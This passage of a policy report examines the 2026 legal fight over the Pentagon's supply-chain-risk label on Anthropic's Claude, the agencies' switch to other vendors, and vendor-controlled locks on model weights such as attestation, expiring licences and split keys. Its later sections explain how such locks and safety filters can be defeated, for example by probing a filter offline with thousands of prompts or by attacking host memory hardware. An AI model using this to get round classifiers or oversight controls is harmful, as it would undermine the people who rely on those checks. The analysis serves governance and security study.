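It relied on trust for that, arguing that Anthropic had become publicly hostile and might alter a model "preemptively and surreptitiously" to reflect the company's moral and policy views. Lin saw no reason to expect secret sabotage from a company that had openly insisted on its terms.

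The government's argument is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. A company willing to tamper secretly with its models could agree to that term and tamper anyway, so its agreement would not have protected the department. The demand makes more sense if the department mainly wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

### Two laws and two courts

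Hegseth based his determination of 3 March on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the litigation. Lin's court heard the challenge under section 3252, a 2010 law. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

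Anthropic won temporary relief in only one of the cases. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures while that case continued. The administration then removed the labels from Anthropic and took other steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law, so the department could continue removing Claude. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

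The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
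| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 definition. She read the law as aimed at hacks and other covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. She wrote that the limits on the secretary's power would mean nothing if a supplier became an "adversary" by being stubborn.

The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth stated that none was, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives. The most obvious was to use the ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The government replied that those rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael's memorandum had not raised that concern.

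Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. The ruling does not require the department to buy Claude.

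Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. His point is a good reason for a military to avoid such a vendor, but a weaker reason for the measures Lin was reviewing, because they also applied to agencies not involved in military operations.

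An early analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, had similarly accepted that Claude raised some real questions about a vendor's reliability but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. He opened with three reasons:

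- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent some tasks.
- On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

These reasons do not include a kill switch, because the majority's reading of the law did not require one. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy, and the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

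A refusal that a vendor trains into a model before delivery, and announces, can therefore count as a supply chain risk. This matters for vendors other than Anthropic too, because a trained refusal is the main technical restriction that still works after a vendor hands over a model.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The 2018 law lets the government delay notice for an urgent national security reason, and the majority concluded that the department had informed Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond.

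Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government reported that she said at the hearing in May, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness." In her dissent, she argued from the law's wording and history that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

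Henderson's reading seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a threat to a supply chain, though two of Congress's word choices support the majority. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the 2010 law has "an adversary". But the other items are things like sabotage, and a phrase such as "or otherwise" at the end of a list usually covers more of the same kind. Also, if manipulating a product only means controlling it skilfully, every software company manipulates its product by designing it.

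Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words show which threats it had in mind.

The courts interpreted different laws, so both could be right about what those laws mean. Their accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. Katsas described a dispute over the use of Claude in an operation, but Lin found only a question from one Anthropic executive. Katsas counted refusals to government users as evidence of risk, while Lin treated the CDC incident as a problem that Anthropic had helped to fix.

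The majority's definition could also apply to OpenAI, because the company says both its models and its filter can refuse user requests. The main difference is that OpenAI signed the "all lawful purposes" term. The department would still have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but after this ruling a vendor can't be sure that being open about its safeguards will protect it.

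### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment.

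According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

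The court's decision may have little effect on the classified systems. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the department will not have to reinstall Claude, and other vendors' models will probably have replaced it by then. Anthropic would regain the right to compete for contracts, and other vendors would know more about what they can safely refuse.

### How quickly agencies left Claude

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California collected their announcements and internal messages.

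| Agency | Date in 2026 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | 27 February | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| Treasury | 2 March | Announced an end to all use, with the models gone by the end of the week |
| Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
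| Defense Department | 5 March | Ordered removal within 180 days |

The technical steps were simple. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall rules to block all the department's users from Anthropic's tools. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from its website.

Agencies that had only cut off access could also restore it quickly when Lin blocked Trump's order in March.

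The Defense Department's order was much broader, covering every system and network and the lists and marketplaces through which the department buys technology. Officials also had to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. They were to remove Claude "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

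The 180 days, counted from 5 March, ended on 1 September. About 10% of the classified work had still not moved to other vendors when Michael spoke to reporters that month.

### Why classified systems took longer

The systems that were slower to stop using the model were the classified ones, which Anthropic could not reach. The department and its contractors ran the model there, which should have made stopping easier, because they could have shut it down on the day of the order without asking Anthropic. They kept it running because people were using it.

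The civilian dates mostly record when agencies stopped using Claude, not when they had replaced it. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", although it had already announced that it would disable Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The Defense Department's 90% figure measures work that has moved to another vendor, which is much harder than stopping use.

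Trump also set different deadlines, telling most agencies to stop immediately but giving those like the Defense Department six months. These deadlines explain at least some of the gap, though officials presumably allowed some agencies more time because they expected the work there to take longer.

Much of that work comes from integration. A person who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another one the same day, but when a model is part of a larger application, engineers have to rewrite the standing instructions, check that the new model's answers work with the rest of the software, and test everything again. For example, a new model that formats dates differently could break the next step of a program without anyone noticing at first.

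Trade associations told Lin's court that their members might have to "reengineer their government offerings" to keep their defence contracts. Some products contained work that contractors had done with Claude's help, and the associations said there was no clear guidance on how the rules applied to those products. Having to trace every piece of software that a model helped write would make replacing the model even harder.

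Integration only partly explains the order in which systems moved. According to Michael, Palantir's applications had stopped using Claude months before September, perhaps because a language model is usually only a small part of them. Palantir also had large contracts to protect and engineers who knew the software well. An office with a smaller system but no such engineers could have taken longer.

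Classified hosting caused a different kind of delay, because someone had to bring the replacement onto the classified network, test it and get it approved before any work could move. A civilian agency could switch to a model already approved for its network. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but its safeguards were still under negotiation the following week, and the department did not announce its eight agreements until May.

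The best explanation is that classified hosting delayed the arrival of a replacement, and integration determined how much work remained after it arrived. The public record does not show how long the replacement took to arrive or how long the remaining work took.

One civilian case supports the view that integrated systems can switch to another model when one is available. An Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The court did not say how long the switch took or how much the partner had to rebuild.

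### Several vendors instead of one

The department has since tried to avoid depending on one vendor again. Eight firms have signed up for classified networks, and GenAI.mil has models from three companies, so the department can turn to another vendor if one withholds its next model.

Having models from more than one vendor reduces every vendor's leverage over the department, including vendors that accepted its terms. A company that wants to add a restriction to its next model has to consider that the department already has a rival's model installed. Engineers could also look for tampering by sending the same important question to two vendors' models and having a person check the answer when they disagree. To avoid that check, a saboteur at one company would need the other model to make the same mistake.

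The arrangement also requires more testing. The vendors' models refuse different requests and fail in different ways, so the department has to check every new version of each one.

Even with eight signed agreements, the department may find an application hard to move. If engineers have built and tested it with only one model, its users depend on that model's vendor and could face months of work if they lost access to the model. The department could avoid this by testing its most important applications with a second model and repeating the tests whenever either vendor supplies a new version.

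## Technical locks on weights that have left the vendor

A vendor that has handed over its weights can refuse to supply the next version, but the agency can keep running the copy it has. Encryption could give the vendor some control over that copy too. The vendor would deliver encrypted weights that the agency's machine could decrypt only under conditions the vendor had set. Companies already sell locks like this to stop people from copying models. Using one to enforce a usage policy is technically possible, but it would give a vendor much the same power the Defense Department accused Anthropic of having.

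### How the lock works

Engineers call the method confidential computing. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company with the maker of Claude, sets out a design that would work like this on an agency's server:

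1. The vendor encrypts the weights and delivers the files. They can sit on ordinary storage, because nobody can use them without the key.
2. The server starts a small program, the loader, inside the protected area. The hardware disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch it run.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the loader, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program at all. It then signs the hash with a secret key of its own. This signed proof of what software is running is an attestation.
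4. A key service, which stores the decryption key, checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the vendor approved.
5. If they match, the service sends the key in a form that only that protected area can open. The loader decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The administrator can still switch the server off, but cannot copy the weights. The lock also protects the model's trained refusals from retraining, because the weights are readable only inside the protected area and the approved loader can leave out training code. If someone adds that code, the loader's hash changes and the key service withholds the key.

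The agency's staff could not watch the loader while it ran on their classified network, so the agency would want to inspect it first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the loader's source code, build it independently, and check that the result is identical.

Anyone who can edit the key service's rules can, in effect, decrypt the model. A vendor can run the service itself if the agency's server can reach it. On an air-gapped network, the service has to run inside the network, on premises the agency controls, and the vendor would probably want it in a protected area of its own. The service also needs a way to check attestations without contacting the chip maker. Fortanix, a security company, offers this for air-gapped sites, using trust data loaded in advance.

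### Requiring a classifier

The vendor could put a classifier and its settings inside the program that the hardware measures. If the agency removed the classifier, or raised its blocking threshold so high that it blocked almost nothing, the hash would change and the server would not get the key the next time it started.

Jin, Duan and colleagues built part of this system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). They ran a public safety filter in a protected area on Amazon's servers and produced a signed proof that the filter had run before each answer. They then tried 210 times to cheat by altering the filter's code, the proof or the answer, and the checks caught every attempt. Responses took about 34% longer on average. The language model ran elsewhere, so the experiment did not test a lock on weights.

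The proof shows that the filter ran, but it can still be wrong. In the experiment, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues also warn that a developer who has the filter's code can practise getting past it. An agency could do much the same with a secret filter by trying thousands of prompts on its own network, where the vendor would not see the attempts. The lock also cannot help a filter distinguish an internal security investigation from surveillance if analysts type the same request for both.

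*KNOX* (2026), a research proposal, would derive a policy for each task from the user's prompt and the applicable regulations, and enforce it in protected hardware. A signature would tie the policy to those regulations, so nobody could later substitute a more permissive policy. Someone would still have to decide which regulations apply. In the Defense Department, that would presumably be the lawyers who already decide what "lawful" means.

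To replace a faulty filter, the vendor has to approve the new version's hash and withdraw approval of the old one. If the old hash stays approved, an operator could still load the faulty version and receive the key.

### Licences that run out

A lock that checks only at start-up has no effect on a model that is already running, so a server that nobody restarted could keep answering prompts for months after the vendor withdrew its approval. To end use on a particular date, the vendor would have to build the expiry into the loader, so that the loader erases the weights from memory when the licence runs out.

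An expiry date needs a trustworthy clock, and on an air-gapped network the operator normally sets the clock. An operator who turned it back from July to May would gain two months of use. The loader would need a clock that the operator cannot change or a usage counter that the operator cannot reset.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing for AI chips, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation. Once that is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents a version for firmware, the chip's built-in control software. Its example licence carries a regulator's signature and allows one particular chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, that would last just under eight days.

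Chip licences would be a crude way to enforce one vendor's usage policy. When the licence ran out, every program on the chip would stop or slow down, including other vendors' models. The chip maker or a regulator would issue the licence, so Anthropic or OpenAI would have to persuade that issuer to withhold it.

Renewal does not require a network connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could request extensions digitally or through "human-mediated workflows". For a classified network, an officer could carry in a signed code. Each code would name one machine and have a higher serial number than the last, so nobody could reuse an old code. A good design would not need the machine to send anything back, because taking information out of a classified network is much harder than bringing it in.

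| Lock | What ends permission | What it needs on an air-gapped network | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key released at start-up | A restart after approval ends | A key service inside the network | On sale, to prevent theft |
| Licence with an end date | The date | A clock the operator cannot change, and hand-carried renewals | Common for ordinary software; no known government use to enforce an AI usage policy |
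| Chip-level offline licence | A set amount of computation | A counter the operator cannot reset, and hand-carried renewals | Proposed |

### What companies sell now

Nvidia publishes a design for running closed models on customers' own machines. The vendor keeps control of the weights, while the customer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. The vendor sees neither the prompts nor the answers.

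In April, the cloud company Cirrascale announced an air-gapped server that runs Gemini and uses confidential computing. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told the technology news site VentureBeat that the weights exist only in temporary memory and vanish when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protected area, the machine shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Cirrascale lists defence among the industries it wants to serve. A military buyer would have to consider what happens if rough handling triggers the shutdown, since the nearest replacement could be far away.

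Other vendors are less far along. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed May documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none of them offered attested inference through its ordinary API. Ansari judged that they could do so within two or three years if a regulator required it, because the technology exists and the companies just haven't built it into their products. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is still "researching and building" the technology.

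Speed is no longer a serious objection to confidential computing if the software is tuned for it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in how much text Nvidia's H100 chips could process. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of only 1% to 3% on a newer generation of chips, but 30% to 40% with unadjusted standard software. On an eight-chip server, a 3% loss equals the output of about a quarter of one chip, and a 35% loss equals that of nearly three chips.

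Most of the avoidable loss comes from encrypting each instruction that the main processor sends to the AI chip, which adds about 12 microseconds. Sending the instructions in one bundle removes nearly all of that delay. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

No public evidence shows a government deployment using a lock like this to enforce a usage policy. A classified system could have an unannounced one. Claude Gov, the best-documented classified deployment, evidently had none, since Anthropic's limits there were purely contractual.

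### Would it hold against the agency itself?

Confidential computing works best when the person who wants the weights cannot get at the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's version, explains that the design relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack it. Researchers have broken this kind of protection by interfering with a machine's memory hardware. A commercial cloud company has a reputation to protect, but when an agency hosts the model itself, the host is the party the vendor wants to restrain.

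Attestation also proves only which code is running, so a flaw in the approved loader could let someone in without touching the hardware.

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI use against different opponents, including a state that runs the model itself. He found that 17 were inadequate against such a state and three gave partial protection. Attestation was one of the three, because a state cannot easily forge the signatures but might compromise the systems that produce them. The United States might not need to break in, since the companies behind the main attestation systems are American and the government could pressure them.

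A lock could still be useful against a government. It would stop an employee or contractor from removing the classifier without permission. An agency's leaders could probably defeat it, but they would have to order specialists to attack a supplier's equipment, and it would be hard to claim later that they had misunderstood the contract.

### A lock the vendor controls

If Claude Gov had needed a new code from Anthropic every 30 days, Michael's warning about a shut-off during an operation would have been largely right, because Anthropic could have stopped the model by not issuing the next code.

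Michael has since said that "the rules and the policies of the United States military" cannot be in one company's hands (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Disclosing the lock might not protect a vendor either, because the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" to cover restrictions a vendor imposes openly.

The department would have much less reason to object to a lock that only prevents copying. If the key service runs on the department's network and the licence has no end date, the vendor cannot stop the model remotely. The department's staff would still need to be able to restart it without the vendor's help.

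The length of the term matters most in an expiring licence. If it lasts a year, an agency could misuse the model for most of that time before the vendor could do anything, and many operations would be over by then. A one-week licence would limit the misuse, but a delay in the courier bringing the renewal could shut down an intelligence system. The vendor also cannot see the prompts, so its best evidence for refusing a renewal would often be a newspaper report.

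### Sharing the key

Someone other than the vendor can control a lock. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to divide a key among several people so that a chosen number of them must agree to use it. Existing proposals for chip licences give control to a regulator or an international body. There seems to be no detailed public plan for sharing the key to a government's language model.

If the key is the number 7, the line y = 7 + 3x can encode it. The department gets the point (1, 10), the vendor (2, 13) and an inspector general (3, 16). Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with enormous numbers. Each holder would check the attestation and then send its share directly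 to the protected area, so that no one person ever had the whole key.

The key could be split into three shares, held by the vendor, the department and its inspector general. If any two shares were enough to run the model, the department could not run it alone, but the vendor could stop the department only if the inspector general also refused. If all three were required, the vendor would have a veto, and the department would almost certainly reject the arrangement. The department would be most likely to accept a key split only between itself and its inspector general.

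Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside government agencies. Their staff can hold clearances, read logs and interview analysts, so they could find out where a million phone transcripts came from, which neither a filter nor a vendor can do. An inspector general could also review a sample of the logs before approving each renewal. But a vendor that relied on an inspector general to protect its red lines would depend on someone the president can remove and replace. Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

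Federal judges are much harder to remove. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already reviews some surveillance requests in secret, so its judges could hold a share of the key to a system set up to process bulk data about Americans. This would work for a planned surveillance programme, where an agency can wait days or weeks for a decision, but not for missile defence or ranking targets during a battle. The court would need new legal authority for the role, and it would depend heavily on the government's description of the data.

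Whoever holds the shares, the department would need a way to keep using the model if a renewal failed to arrive during a war. A sealed emergency code could unlock it for 72 hours and create a record that the inspector general had to review. A commander could use the code without asking anyone first, but would have to justify the decision afterwards.
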